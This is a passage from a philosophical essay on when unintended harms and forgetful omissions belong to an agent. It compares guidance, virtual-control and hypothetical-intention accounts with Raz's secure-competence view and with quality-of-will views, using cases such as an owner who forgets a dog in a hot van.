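Carter (2023) reports in *The Coast is Not Clear* that Alfred Mele objected to both parts of Frankfurt's condition. In one version of the story, a demon who can read the driver's mind would paralyse him if he decided to intervene. The driver is not in a position to intervene, yet he is coasting on purpose. In another version, a reckless driver has decided to keep coasting no matter what. He is not prepared to intervene, yet he too is coasting on purpose. Carter answers the second objection by taking "prepared" to mean "able", since even a reckless driver heading for a cliff might brake if he saw his family in the road. This reply allows the reckless driver's coasting to count as an action, but it makes guidance depend on what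 he can do rather than on what he is inclined to do.

Other people may also be ready to intervene. In *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, Di Nucci discusses a story that Frankfurt used for a different purpose. Black wants Jones to kill Smith, and will take control of Jones's brain if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones kills Smith for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Di Nucci argues that if Black had taken over, the killing would not have been Jones's action, because Jones would have had no control over it. He also suggests that, on the guidance view, Black takes part in the killing even when he does nothing, since he could have corrected or stopped what Jones was doing. Similarly, a driving instructor with a second brake pedal may be partly responsible for how the learner drives, but a passenger who could grab the wheel is not driving the car.

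### Virtual control

Frankfurt's condition concerns a particular movement. Philip Pettit applies a similar idea to motives and patterns of behaviour. *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes* (Pettit 2000) begins with a puzzle. Economists explain a great deal of behaviour by self-interest, yet in ordinary life people seem to act for other reasons, such as helping a friend because she asked or returning a phone call because it would be rude not to. Pettit suggests that self-interest is present in these cases without being active. People follow custom and habit unless doing so threatens to go too far against their interests. Then "alarm bells" ring, and they start to consider their own advantage and usually act on it.

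A motive virtually controls a pattern of behaviour if something else is producing the behaviour, but the motive would take over if the behaviour stopped serving it well enough. Pettit compares such a motive to a row of posts on either side of a ball rolling in a straight line. The ball never touches the posts, so they don't explain why it is rolling or why it has kept straight so far, but they do explain why it would keep to roughly the same line if something knocked it sideways. Pettit calls this resilience. He quotes a similar remark by David Lewis about habits that happen to serve a person's desires. Lewis says that conscious reasoning would override such a habit if it stopped serving them.

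Some of Pettit's examples involve serious harm. American slave-holders described slave-holding in terms of religious duty, but Pettit thinks that economic interest can explain why the practice was so resilient until the Civil War, because that interest would have sustained it if other reasons had weakened. He similarly explains why people fail to oppose oppressive states. They may justify their inaction in other ways, but if those justifications failed, they would still be tempted to leave the risks to others. Slave-holders knew that they were holding slaves, so the first example is not unintended harm. The second is closer to it, because people who stay at home may not want the state to hurt anyone. Their self-interest helps to explain why it would be so hard to get them to act, even if they never think about that interest.

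### Habits

Habits are a good test of these accounts because people act on them without deciding to, and often without noticing. Di Nucci (2013), in *Mindlessness*, describes a driver taking his partner to the airport along a route that partly overlaps with his drive to work. He has not forgotten about the airport, but he takes his usual turning for work out of habit. Suppose his partner misses her flight as a result.

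The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a deep opposition between philosophers who treat intention as a mental state that explains intentional action and those who do not. The two sides disagree about habits. Causal theorists hold that habitual actions still depend on background beliefs, desires or intentions. On their view, a driver's intention to get to work sets off a routine that he no longer has to think about. Pollard (2002), in *Habits in action*, set out to correct the neglect of habits in the philosophy of action. Both he and Di Nucci deny that such background states explain habitual actions.

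One difficulty is that the background states would have to be very specific. Di Nucci explains that Davidson's theory requires a belief about the action under the description that makes it intentional. Someone who intentionally flips a switch must have a belief about flipping the switch, not just about turning on the light. A commuter would therefore need a belief about each gear change and each glance in the mirror, and commuters seem unlikely to have all of these. Di Nucci accepts that people have intentions and that their intentions may play some causal role, but he denies that causes of this specific kind are necessary and sufficient for acting intentionally.

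He also cites research by Sian Beilock and colleagues on golfers. Experts played better under time pressure than without it, and worse when they could concentrate on their swing than when they had to count tones from a recorder. Novices did better when they had time and could concentrate. The research shows that good golfers don't need to think about their swing, but they may still intend to hit the ball, and a causal theorist can say that this one intention is enough.

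Bratman's account supports this answer. Changing gear lies in the motivational potential of an intention to drive to work, so the commuter doesn't need a separate intention to change gear. But the answer is less convincing on the day of the flight, when he intends to go to the airport and turning towards his office does nothing to carry out that intention. Nor does he have a virtual intention of going to work, because on Suárez's conditions a contrary intention cancels an earlier one. A causal theorist could point to some narrower intention, such as getting through the junction safely, but that wouldn't explain why he turned towards the office, which his habit does.

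The driver guided the car round the corner, since he would have straightened the wheel if the car had drifted towards the kerb. But he did not guide it away from the airport, because he was going the wrong way and did nothing to correct that. Whether someone is guiding a movement therefore depends on what counts as going wrong, much as whether an action is intentional depends on how we describe it.

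Di Nucci leaves open how we should judge the missed flight. Perhaps the turn was a full action and the driver has no excuse, although his partner should not suspect him of ill will. Perhaps the habit overpowered him, and she should show some understanding. Or perhaps he is responsible for having a habit that is useful on most days but occasionally causes a mistake. Di Nucci compares this habit with an older man's habit of taking an umbrella even on mild days, which saves him from checking the weather every morning.

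Di Nucci suggests that, on this last view, it may be crucial whether the driver would have been willing to give up the whole habit to avoid missing this one flight. He might well not have been, since the habit saves him effort every working day. He would obviously have turned round if he had noticed that he was driving to the office by mistake, but that is a different question from whether he would have given up the habit.

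### Carelessness and indifference

Suppose another owner, Victor, leaves his dog in a van at the same school on the same day as Alessandra. A similar dispute keeps him there for hours, and he too never thinks about the dog. Unlike Alessandra, he would have gone on arguing if he had thought about it, because the dog's suffering matters very little to him. Nobody watching the two owners that afternoon could have told which of them cared about their dog.

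The table applies each account to leaving the dog in the van for hours.

| Account | Question about the owner | Alessandra | Victor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual intention | Did the owner intend this at the time? | No | No |
| Virtual intention | Was the owner acting on an earlier intention to do this? | No | No |
| Habitual intention | Had the owner once intended this and never given it up? | No | No |
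| Policy | Was the owner following a policy of doing this? | No | No |
| Motivational potential | Did the owner knowingly do this while carrying out another intention? | No | No |
| Guidance | Would the owner have let this go on after noticing it? | No | Yes |
| Virtual control | Would some other motive have kept the owner at the school if forgetfulness had not? | No | Yes |
| Interpretative intention | Would the owner have intended this after thinking about the dog? | No | Yes |

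Any intentions Alessandra has towards the dog are good. When she parked, she meant to come back within minutes, and she never changed her mind, so all afternoon she has a habitual intention of going back, though it has no effect on her. She also has an interpretative intention of letting the dog out. Victor's interpretative intention is to stay at the school. Even he would not have intended the dog to suffer, because its suffering, though foreseen, would have been neither his end nor a means to it.

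The question about guidance stretches Frankfurt's account, which was about bodily movements. The coasting driver is watching the road, but neither owner is watching the van. Both owners know where the dog is and could remember this at any moment. In this respect they are like Di Nucci's traveller who isn't thinking about the fact that his plane is going to London, England, and unlike the one who has unwittingly boarded a plane to London, Ontario. But nothing prompts the owners to remember the dog, whereas the driver is ready to brake without being reminded that he is in a car. That is why the table includes what each owner would have done after noticing. If we read "prepared" as "able", as Carter does, the difference between the owners disappears, because both were able to walk out to the van.

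Pettit's notion of resilience describes the difference well, because only Victor's omission would have survived a reminder. If a passer-by had come in and mentioned a dog in a hot van, Alessandra would have run outside, but Victor would have nodded and gone back to the argument.

So the accounts that require an intention of some kind, past or present, cover neither owner, and the hypothetical ones cover only Victor, because they pick out indifference but not plain carelessness. They also miss anyone who would have taken more care if the danger had occurred to them. The workman in Hart's example would presumably have looked before throwing the slates if he had thought of the people below. On Davidson's test he still injured the passer-by, because he threw the slates on purpose, but none of the hypothetical tests connects him with his failure to look. Similarly, the forgetful friend would have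 called if she had remembered the birthday.

For most readers of Sher's story, Alessandra's devotion to the dog does not settle whether her lapse was her own. It should settle this if only indifference makes an omission like Victor's the agent's own. This is a difficulty for anyone who accepts the result above and says that Alessandra's lapse merely happened to her.

### Does a hypothetical intention explain anything?

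Suárez rejected the view that an act can be good because of an end the person would have had in mind if they had thought of it. One of his reasons was that a statement about what someone would have intended does not describe anything real in the person. The Catholic Encyclopedia makes a similar point about sacraments. A distracted priest can administer one validly because he has a virtual intention, but a habitual or interpretative intention is not enough, since neither can influence what he does.

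Pettit can reply to this objection that his posts explain something about the ball without touching it. In the same way, Victor's indifference explains why a reminder would have made no difference. But nobody reminded him that afternoon, and he left the dog in the van because he forgot about it, just as Alessandra did.

Victor may have forgotten about the dog because he doesn't care about it. In that case his indifference had a real effect, and we don't need to ask what he would have done. But he may also, like Alessandra, have forgotten because a dispute about his child took up all his attention. The hypothetical tests give the same result in both cases, although his indifference contributed to the harm only in the first.

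Suárez also objected that only God could know what a person would have intended. This seems too pessimistic, since we can learn a lot about Victor from how he reacts when he finds the dog unconscious and from how he has treated it in the past. A more serious objection is that such a disposition is not enough for blame. Following Augustine, Suárez says that God will not judge us for what we would have done if certain occasions had arisen or certain thoughts had come to us. This seems right about a person who would have taken bribes in a job they never got. Victor's case differs in that he really did leave his dog in the van, and the hypothetical question is only about how to understand what he did. Still, the thought of leaving it there to suffer never came to him, so Suárez would not blame him for how he would have responded to it.

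Conditionals about what people would have done can also be false when the disposition behind them is real. Mele's demon masks the driver's readiness to brake, as foam masks the fragility of a glass. Attitudes can be masked too. Suppose Alessandra panics in emergencies and would have frozen if she had remembered the dog. Then she would not have let it out, although she is no less devoted to it. Or suppose the head teacher campaigns for animal welfare, and Victor would have rushed outside and saved the dog to avoid embarrassment. He is still just as indifferent to it. Philosophers call a disposition "finkish" if it disappears in the conditions that ought to trigger it. If the thought of the dog's suffering would have softened Victor, his indifference is finkish, and what he would have done after thinking about the dog is a poor guide to his attitude while he wasn't thinking about it.

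The obvious reply is to ask about the disposition itself and treat the conditional only as evidence for it. Di Nucci suggests something like this for guidance. He thinks we might explain a person's capacity to intervene in terms of dispositions, which people can have even when nothing brings them out. This deals with both the demon and Alessandra's panic. But it means asking what Victor is like instead of what he would have done, and we would still need to know whether his disposition had anything to do with the harm.

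Another problem is that we can ask what someone would have intended about almost anything. Victor would also have ignored a stranger's dog in a car on the next street, but we don't think he left that dog to suffer. The father in Coppens's story would have approved of the larger gift, but he didn't make it. Like almost anyone, Zimmerman's Sam would have gone into the department store if he had known about the prize.

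Asking only about things the person did or failed to do does not help much, because Victor also failed to rescue the stranger's dog. To explain the difference, we have to say that one dog was his, that he shut it in the van, and that it was up to him to let it out. These facts about what he did earlier and what he owed the dog do not depend on what he would have intended.

The answer also depends on how much thought we imagine the person giving the question. In Rosen's example, a father in 1952 saves for his sons' education but not for his daughters'. He would probably not have changed his mind if the question had briefly occurred to him, but he might have after a year of arguing with a clever daughter. Penner meets the same difficulty when he tries to reconcile Suárez's second and third accounts of interpretative intention. If we ask instead what an ideally rational person would intend,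 and idealise people so far that only one answer is possible, their actual intentions no longer matter. A wiser and better-informed Victor might have cared about his dog and gone straight out to the van, but the actual Victor, who stayed at the school, was not like that.

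## Harm as the failure of a competence

Alessandra would have run out to the van if anyone had mentioned the dog, so what she would have intended does not make the omission hers. On a competence view, the lapse is hers because it was a failure of an ability she has. She can normally rely on herself to remember an animal in her care, and that afternoon she failed to. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and ethics, developed the idea in *Responsibility and the Negligence Standard* (2010) and in his book *From Normativity to Responsibility* (2011).

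### The legal idea of negligence

Raz built his account around negligence, as his mentor H. L. A. Hart had done in 1961. In law, people are negligent if they breach a duty to take care towards someone and the breach harms that person. Greenberg, in *But What Does that Say About Me?*, gives the example of a doctor who fails to ask about her patient's allergies and prescribes a drug the patient is allergic to.

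*Dimensions of Negligence in Criminal and Tort Law* (Simons 2002) distinguishes two kinds of fault that are both called negligence. In tort law, which deals with compensation, negligence is mostly a matter of conduct, in which someone creates an unreasonable risk that they could and should have prevented by taking a precaution. In modern criminal law, it is mostly a matter of being unaware of a risk. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes, someone who causes a death purposely or knowingly commits murder. Someone who causes a death by taking an unjustifiable risk they are aware of is reckless and commits manslaughter. If they were unaware of the risk but should have been aware of it, they commit negligent homicide, provided they fell grossly short of reasonable care.

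Herstein notes that legal negligence does not usually depend on the particular person's competence, so a court may find people negligent for missing a standard they cannot reliably meet. For Raz and Hart, a substandard performance is not enough, and it also matters how the lapse relates to the person who had it.

### Why intention and control are not enough

Raz rejects the principle that we are responsible for our intentional actions and nothing else. Some intentional actions, such as those we perform under hypnosis, are not ours in the relevant sense. Greenberg gives the example of *R v Kingston* (1994), an English case in which a would-be blackmailer drugged a man with paedophilic inclinations and encouraged him to assault a boy. The man argued that he would not have done so without the drugs. The courts convicted him because he had still intended the act, and Greenberg thinks the conviction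 was unjust.

The principle also excludes too much. If we were responsible only for what we did intentionally, we would never be responsible for forgetting, yet Raz thinks we are firmly convinced that negligence is possible and common.

Raz also rejects what *Moral Luck*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the Control Principle, which says that people can be morally judged for something only to the extent that it depended on things they could control. He accepts that control matters in many cases, but denies that we are responsible only for what we control. In his example, a driver forgets to check his brakes and runs into the car in front. If the driver had decided to skip the check, his capacity to respond to reasons would have guided the omission. Because he just forgot, that capacity didn't guide it, but Raz thinks he is still responsible for the crash.

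Someone might answer that the driver's capacities were guiding him all along, because he was driving to work for good reasons. Greenberg replies that these reasons explain why he was on the road, but we want to explain why he hit the car. He hit it because he had forgotten the brakes. Davidson's test counts the collision as the driver's doing because he was driving intentionally. Raz connects it to him through the forgetting, which is what people would complain about.

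### Rational functioning and secure competence

Raz replaces both ideas with the Rational Functioning Principle, according to which we are responsible for conduct that results from the working of our powers of rational agency, whether they succeed or fail. These powers to respond to reasons guide what we do when they succeed. When they malfunction, an intention may slip our mind, or we may fail to form an intention that we would have formed if our background beliefs had come to mind at the right moment.

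This sounds like the interpretative intention of the previous section, but Raz uses what the person would have intended as evidence that something went wrong. The malfunction actually happened and contributed to the harm, so he doesn't have to rely on an intention that nobody formed.

The principle covers the lapse directly and the harm derivatively. The driver is responsible for failing to check the brakes because that failure was a malfunction of his own powers, and he is responsible for the crash because it resulted from that failure.

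Raz recognises two limits on responsibility. A person is not responsible if something such as sleep, drugs or amnesia has blocked or suspended their powers. Nor are they responsible for a failure outside their "domain of secure competence", which contains the things they can do easily and can count on doing when they try, unless something like a fainting fit intervenes. For someone with dementia, remembering to check the brakes may take superhuman effort, so forgetting to check them falls outside the domain.

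A person can be able to do something without having a secure competence in it. Herstein can make a lay-up, the easiest shot in basketball, but no longer reliably. If he seriously tries and misses several in a row, his team may be disappointed, but he has not been negligent. A professional who missed the same shots would be open to criticism.

Raz supports this limit by describing what these competences mean to us. Our self-respect, pride and shame depend partly on what we can rely on ourselves to do, and people who lose such abilities through illness can feel they are losing their sense of who they are. When we accept responsibility for a lapse, we affirm that we are still masters of the ability and, in Raz's words, "deny that we are disabled in the relevant regards". A father who says "I should have remembered" after leaving his daughter waiting at the station accepts criticism and also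 claims that he is still someone who can be relied on to remember her.

Raz separates responsibility from liability to blame, punishment or compensation. A person may be responsible for something and still have a good excuse for it. His notion of responsibility is therefore close to what attributability means in this debate.

### A bus driver and a hot car

Suppose a bus driver with twenty years' experience is brooding over a quarrel when he drives through a red light at a junction where he has stopped thousands of times, and injures a pedestrian. His powers of rational agency were at work, since he was steering, watching the traffic and keeping to his route, but they failed to make him brake for the red light. Nothing had suspended them, as a seizure would have. Stopping at lights is about as secure as any competence he has. He is responsible for failing to stop and, derivatively, for the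 pedestrian's injury.

Alessandra's case starts the same way. She knew that the dog was in the van, that the day was hot and that time was passing. If she had connected these beliefs, she would have gone outside. Raz describes just this sort of failure. Nothing suspended her powers, either. The dispute upset and absorbed her, but she was reasoning, remembering what the school had told her and arguing back.

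It is harder to say whether remembering the dog was within her domain of secure competence, because the answer seems to depend on how we describe the task. She could certainly remember the dog on an ordinary trip to the school. But she may never have had to keep a dog in mind through hours of argument about her child, and almost anyone might find that difficult.

Herstein's refinement of Raz may help. Greenberg explains it with a rugby player who makes nine kicks out of ten but regularly misses, and only sometimes scores, from inside her own half. Herstein suggests counting only the kicks that fall within her stable rate of success, so a miss from that distance would not be a failure of competence. Perhaps Alessandra was like a player kicking from her own half.

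There is good reason to doubt this, because a kicker has one attempt, while Alessandra had several hours to remember the dog and needed to remember it only once. Someone with a good memory might easily forget for twenty minutes, but forgetting for a whole afternoon is further from what she can normally expect of herself. Bernecker cites Alessandra's clean record against finding a fault in her character, but the record supports Raz's account because it is evidence that she had the competence.

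Victor, the owner who doesn't care about his dog, also meets Raz's conditions, so Raz's account covers both owners, while the hypothetical tests covered only Victor. For Raz, a lapse can be someone's own even if they are not indifferent. Herstein makes a similar point about a driver who accidentally runs over a pedestrian but would have kept going on purpose if he had recognised the victim as his nemesis. The driver was negligent regardless of what he would have done in that case.

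### Hart on capacity and fair opportunity

Hart was replying to critics who thought that only intention or foresight could justify punishment, so punishing negligence meant punishing people without fault. He answered that people deserve protection from punishment if they could not have helped what they did, but many negligent people could have. He thought punishing them could be justified because they had the normal physical and mental capacities to do what the law requires, and a fair opportunity to use them. The mental capacities include thinking before acting, remembering what needs doing and telling dangerous situations from harmless ones.

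Hart's workman on the roof could have looked into the street before throwing down the slates. We would say that he couldn't help it only if there were a special reason, such as a defective memory or a history of repeated instruction making no difference. Otherwise, Hart thinks, we can be as confident that he could have thought about what he was doing as we are that an intentional wrongdoer could have done otherwise.

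That confidence depends on what we hold fixed. The workman could have looked if we consider only his eyesight and intelligence, but this is less clear if we also hold fixed that he was tired, distracted and in a hurry. Greenberg thinks Raz largely avoids this difficulty because Raz asks how the conduct came about, not whether the person could have avoided it on that occasion. This seems only partly right. Raz doesn't need to know whether Alessandra could have remembered the dog at four o'clock, but he does need to know whether remembering it under such conditions was a secure competence of hers. To answer that, we have to decide which conditions to include.

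Hart's view has been influential. According to Finkelstein, in *Responsibility for Unintended Consequences*, most criminal law scholars since Hart have favoured liability for negligence, though she argues against them. Herstein agrees with Hart that the capacity to do otherwise is part of negligence, but doesn't think it solves the puzzle about agency. An unused capacity shows that a person could have acted differently, but it doesn't show that their agency was involved in what they did. Raz at least identifies something that happened in the agent and led to the harm.

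Greenberg raises a different objection to both views, which he takes from the legal theorist Andrew Simester. *State v Williams* (1971) concerned two Native American parents in Washington State whose baby had an infected tooth. They thought it was only toothache, and they feared that the authorities would take their son away if they brought him to a doctor, as often happened to Native American children at the time. The infection became gangrenous, the child died, and a court convicted the parents of manslaughter.

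The legal theorist Stephen Garvey compares them with an imaginary couple, Sam and Tiffany, who are rich, educated and busy planning a lavish party. They have some inkling that their child's illness is dangerous, but they are too preoccupied to form the belief that his life is at risk, and the child dies.

The Williamses and Sam and Tiffany all had the capacity to recognise a serious illness and failed to use it properly, yet Greenberg thinks only Sam and Tiffany are to blame. Raz could say that fear had suspended the Williamses' powers, but then he would have to explain why self-absorption had not suspended Sam and Tiffany's. Hart could say that the Williamses had no fair opportunity. Greenberg replies that an opportunity is external to the person, so its presence does not explain why missing it reflects badly on them. Greenberg would keep Raz's conditions and add that a person is to blame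 only if the malfunction shows ill will or too little good will.

Greenberg also thinks blame is out of place for Alessandra and for Clarke's forgotten milk, so he disagrees with Sher and Clarke about their own examples. But he does not deny that these lapses were malfunctions within a domain of competence. The Williamses can still be responsible, in Raz's sense, for failing to see how ill their son was, even if it was wrong to convict them.

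### Vigilance, slips and executive functions

Raz gives no precise definition of a malfunction. Other philosophers have tried to use psychology to identify which capacity fails when someone forgets.

Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas explain many unwitting omissions as failures of vigilance, the capacity to keep track of what matters while doing something else, so that it comes to mind when needed. A parent cooking dinner can be vigilant about a toddler in the next room without thinking about the child constantly. Vigilance takes attention and memory, which are limited, so nobody can be vigilant about everything, and the standard has to depend on what is at stake. Alessandra needed to be more vigilant about her dog than she would have needed to be about a library book on the back seat, which helps explain why people criticise her for a lapse they would hardly notice with the book.

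Santiago Amaya writes about slips, in which someone knows what to do, is able to do it and has not changed their mind, but does something else or nothing at all. Di Nucci's driver slips when he turns towards his office on the way to the airport. A slip is a mistake of performance, like a fluent speaker's stumble over a word, and unlike the errors of someone still learning the language. Amaya and John Doris argue that people also make moral mistakes of this kind, and that these mistakes cannot always be traced to a lack of moral concern.

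William Hirstein, Katrina Sifferd and Tyler Fagan give a more detailed proposal in *Responsible Brains* (2018). They hold that agency consists in the working of executive functions, mental processes that include attention, working memory, planning, inhibition, switching between tasks and monitoring one's own perceptions and behaviour. Making a sandwich uses most of them. A responsible agent has a basic working set of these functions. The agent is responsible for a particular act or omission only if these processes either played a role in it or should have played a role in preventing it.

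The second alternative is meant to cover negligence, but Craig Agule, in *Minding Negligence*, thinks that relying on it concedes the sceptics' point. They complain that negligence consists in the absence of a mental state, and the second alternative is only that a mental process was missing. Agule therefore drops it and looks for executive processes that were actually operating.

Agule's example is the real case of Jeri Dawn Montgomery, who in 2008 was talking on her phone as she drove towards a highway near Houston. She noticed the entrance late, cut in front of a pickup truck and caused a collision in which a passenger in another vehicle died. A court convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. She may never have thought that she was driving dangerously, but she presumably believed that talking on the phone while driving was dangerous, and she knew that she was doing both. Agule calls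 such beliefs the "building blocks" of negligence. Montgomery's executive functions were dealing with the features that made her driving risky, even though she did not put them together and see the risk.

The proposal fits Montgomery's case well, because she was handling the phone and the car at the time, but it fits Alessandra's less well. While Alessandra argued with the school, she was not monitoring the van or the temperature, and she seems not to have been using what she knew about them. To cover her case, Agule would have to count stored beliefs as part of what her executive functions were dealing with. Hirstein, Sifferd and Fagan can easily include her, but only by appealing to what her executive functions should have done.

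### Whether a failed power is an exercised one

The competence view as a whole faces this difficulty, because a power that fails to operate does not seem to be exercised at all. A kicker who misses has exercised her skill badly, but a kicker who forgets to turn up for the match has not exercised it. If forgetting is like staying away from the match, then the power that the competence view appeals to belongs to the agent, but she does not exercise it when she forgets.

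The bus driver is clearly like the kicker who misses. He was driving, and he drove badly. The same may be true of Alessandra if the power in question is her judgement rather than her memory of the dog. All afternoon she was exercising her judgement about whether to stay and argue, and she judged badly because she took no account of something she knew. Her staying was faulty practical reasoning, much as a sum is faulty when someone forgets to carry a digit.

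This reply depends on the person doing something that the forgotten fact should have affected. It works for Clarke's forgotten milk too, since he was choosing his route home. It is weaker for the forgotten birthday, because the friend may have spent the day at work, and the birthday gave her no reason to work differently. She could have called at any time, but she was not exercising some other power badly by not calling, so her lapse looks more like staying away from the match.

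Raz can appeal to symmetry. If the friend had remembered the birthday, the thought would probably have come to her without any effort, and we would still have credited her with remembering. She wouldn't have chosen to remember, so it seems arbitrary to insist that she must have chosen to forget before we can attribute the forgetting to her. This is a strong argument for treating success and failure alike, but it doesn't settle whether both are exercises of agency or neither is. Someone who thinks that agency requires guidance could say that remembering, too, is something that happens to us, and that we are merely glad when it does.

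Raz's appeal to our sense of who we are does not settle the matter either. It explains why we would want to take responsibility for our lapses, and why it might be insulting to tell a competent adult that she couldn't help hers. But a practice can be valuable even if it misdescribes people. Gary Watson, who presents Raz's view sympathetically, suspects that it may only change what sceptics about negligence doubt. A sceptic who doubted that we are responsible for what we do not control will now doubt that a malfunction is something we do.

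### Luck, confidence and unreliable powers

Even very reliable people lapse occasionally. Suppose the bus driver reaches about twenty-five thousand red lights a year and misses one in fifty thousand. On average he will run a red light every two years, and he doesn't choose which one. This time someone was crossing, but another driver with the same record may run a light at an empty junction and never find out.

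The Control Principle implies that we should assess the two drivers alike, which may be right for blame, but only one of them injured somebody. Raz treats such luck as an unavoidable part of acting in the world, and it affects our successes too, since a safe stop depends on the brakes working. Herstein also starts from the fact that fallible agents inevitably have accidents. He concludes that responsibility for a negligent act depends on how well the person exercises their agency in doing that kind of thing to the level of their own competence. This makes the driver's wider record relevant to a lapse that, taken alone, looks like bad luck.

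Vargas objects to the role of confidence in Raz's account. Raz describes secure competence partly in terms of what people are confident of doing, and it is unclear whether the agent's own confidence sets the limit or whether an observer could correct it. Suppose two people drive equally well, but one has always doubted her driving. If confidence is essential, she is responsible for fewer of her mistakes than the other driver, which seems absurd. An overconfident driver raises the opposite problem. Raz could rely on people's actual records instead, but he justified the limit by our sense of who we are, which depends on what people believe about themselves, even when they are wrong.

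Mayr (2024), in *Joseph Raz on responsibility and secure competence*, argues that Raz puts the limit in the wrong place. A failure may reflect on us as rational agents even when the ability that failed was too unreliable to be a secure competence. Imagine a man who sometimes notices when his guests are upset, but not reliably. One evening he goes on teasing a guest because he doesn't notice that the guest is close to tears. On Raz's account, he is not responsible for failing to notice, because noticing is outside his domain of secure competence. Most people would think that the failure was his, and that being bad at noticing was part of the complaint against him.

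Aristotle's careless man is a harder case for Raz. If he has become so careless that he can no longer rely on himself to check anything, checking appears to fall outside his secure competence. The more careless he became, the less he would be responsible for. Raz could reply that the man can still check things without difficulty whenever he sets himself to do it, and that this is the competence that counts. This is a good reply for checking, which people can decide to do, but it doesn't help with noticing and remembering, because a person who could decide to remember something would already have it in mind.

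Mayr proposes supplementing Raz's account with ideas from the quality-of-will approach, which is concerned with the regard for others shown in a person's conduct. The host's failure could then be his own because he pays so little attention to his guests' feelings, no matter how unreliable he is at reading them.

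## Harm as the expression of what a person cares about

If a host goes on teasing a guest who is close to tears, people would complain that he doesn't care about his guests' feelings, and few would ask how reliably he reads faces. Many philosophers think that this sort of complaint explains why unintended harm can be a person's own. In their view, the harm belongs to someone when it shows poor quality of will, which means ill will, indifference or too little regard for others.

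The idea comes from P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), a lecture about whether blame would still make sense if determinism were true. Strawson points out that if someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. Pamela Hieronymi's book on the lecture, *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, quotes Justice Holmes's similar remark that even a dog can tell whether someone kicked it or stumbled over it.

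Strawson calls resentment and gratitude "reactive attitudes" and thinks they reflect a demand for some degree of goodwill from other people. Pleas such as "He didn't mean to" and "He hadn't realized" suggest that a person met this demand even though he caused an injury. Pleas such as "He's only a child" instead give us a reason to stop making the demand of him in the ordinary way.

Not realising something is therefore an excuse only if it is compatible with proper regard. If the host missed his guest's distress because he never thinks about anyone but himself, saying that he hadn't realised only confirms the complaint. Strawson may not have wanted to take this idea very far. De Mesel reports in *P.F. Strawson's Later Work on Freedom and Responsibility* that Strawson later listed a knowledge condition and the ability to do otherwise among the conditions of responsibility.

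Strawson also points out that in some cases, such as deliberate rudeness, the injury lies mainly in the attitude. The forgotten birthday, unlike the hot car, is close to being such a case.

### Arpaly on concern and indifference

Nomy Arpaly holds that people can respond to moral considerations without recognising them as moral. Her best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in Jim, a runaway slave, but finds he can't. Arpaly gives Huck credit for this because he has come to see Jim as a person. Indifference can similarly shape what people do, even if they would sincerely deny being indifferent.

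Björnsson (2022), in *Due Regard*, adapts a series of cases from Arpaly that shows how much ignorance this approach can allow. In each of them, a woman fails to help someone, although she is the only person who could do so and it would cost her very little:

1. She knows that it is wrong not to help, but doesn't care enough to do it.
2. She knows that only she can help, but believes in an egoistic morality that puts her own small benefit first.
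3. She knows that only she can help, but cares too little about morality to conclude that she ought to.
4. She has all the evidence she needs to reach both conclusions, but cares too little to reach either.
5. She has only some signs that something is wrong, which would have made anyone who cared look up, take in the situation and help.
6. She has no such signs.

Those who think, as Zimmerman does, that blame must trace back to knowing wrongdoing will blame her only in the first case. If blame instead requires only that she know the facts that make her conduct wrong, she is to blame in the first three. Björnsson thinks that intuitively the sharp line falls between the fifth and the sixth. In the fifth case, she has made no decision about helping, because her indifference has kept her from finding out that anyone needs help.

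Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder explain caring in terms of desire. They think that to desire something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, in the sense in which rewards and punishments drive learning. A person is to blame for an action when a lack of sufficient desire for the good rationalises it, meaning that the lack makes sense of the action from her point of view. For example, speeding makes sense to a driver who wants to get home early and cares very little about other people's safety.

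Forgetting a birthday is harder to explain this way. Suppose the forgetful friend saw the date on her phone that morning and it meant nothing to her. Her indifference may well explain why, and her case would then resemble the fifth. But she didn't forget in order to get something she wanted more, so her forgetting doesn't make sense in the way that speeding does.

Alessandra does not fit anywhere in the series. There were plenty of signs that something was wrong, since the day was hot and the dispute went on for hours. But unlike the woman in the first five cases, who cares too little, Alessandra cares a great deal about her dog. If Arpaly is right that blame depends on a lack of concern, it is hard to see how she could blame Alessandra.

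### Smith on what people notice and forget

Angela Smith requires a rational connection between a lapse and evaluative judgements that we could ask the person to justify. She adds that the person need not have thought about their reasons or be able to remember them, and that there may be nobody in a position to ask.

Someone who thinks a friend matters tends to remember what matters to that friend. So it makes sense to ask the person who missed the birthday, "How could you forget?" She might admit that she has been taking the friendship for granted. Or she might explain that her mother went into hospital that morning, which would suggest that her forgetting did not reflect any judgement about her friend.

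Alessandra could give an answer of this second sort. She has never thought the dog was unimportant, and a dispute about her child took up all her attention. Smith could look for a different judgement, perhaps that the dispute deserved her attention more than anything else. But Alessandra never compared the dispute with the dog's life, and if she had, she would have left at once. Smith claims only that many unintentional omissions reflect a person's judgements, so she could accept that this one does not. On Smith's account, however, Alessandra would then not be morally responsible for the lapse.

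### Sher on where a lapse comes from

George Sher attributes the lapse to Alessandra because of what caused it. He mainly argues against what he calls the "searchlight view", on which people are responsible only for the features and consequences of an act that they are aware of when they act. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, explains that the searchlight is consciousness, which lights up some of these features and consequences and leaves others in the dark. Sher thinks this view gives the wrong result about people like Julian, a ferry pilot who starts thinking about his girlfriend and runs into rocks marked on his chart.

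According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sher thinks the searchlight view confuses the perspective of a person acting with that of someone judging the act afterwards. People can only use what they are aware of while they are acting, but those who judge them later have no reason to consider only what they were aware of.

Sher requires both that Julian should have known about the rocks and that his failure to know came from the attitudes and traits that make him who he is. The first requirement alone would show only that Julian broke another norm without realising it, and would not explain how something he did not realise can be his own. Sher identifies a person with the physical and psychological states that together sustain their characteristic patterns of conscious and rational activity. What a person should have noticed depends on what they were able to notice and what they needed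 to notice to do their duty.

Alessandra meets these conditions. She had the evidence, was capable of putting it together, and needed to do so to look after her dog. If Sher is right about the story, her concern for her children and her anxiety in conflicts made her forget. The person who missed the birthday also meets them if, for instance, she forgot because of her lasting absorption in her work.

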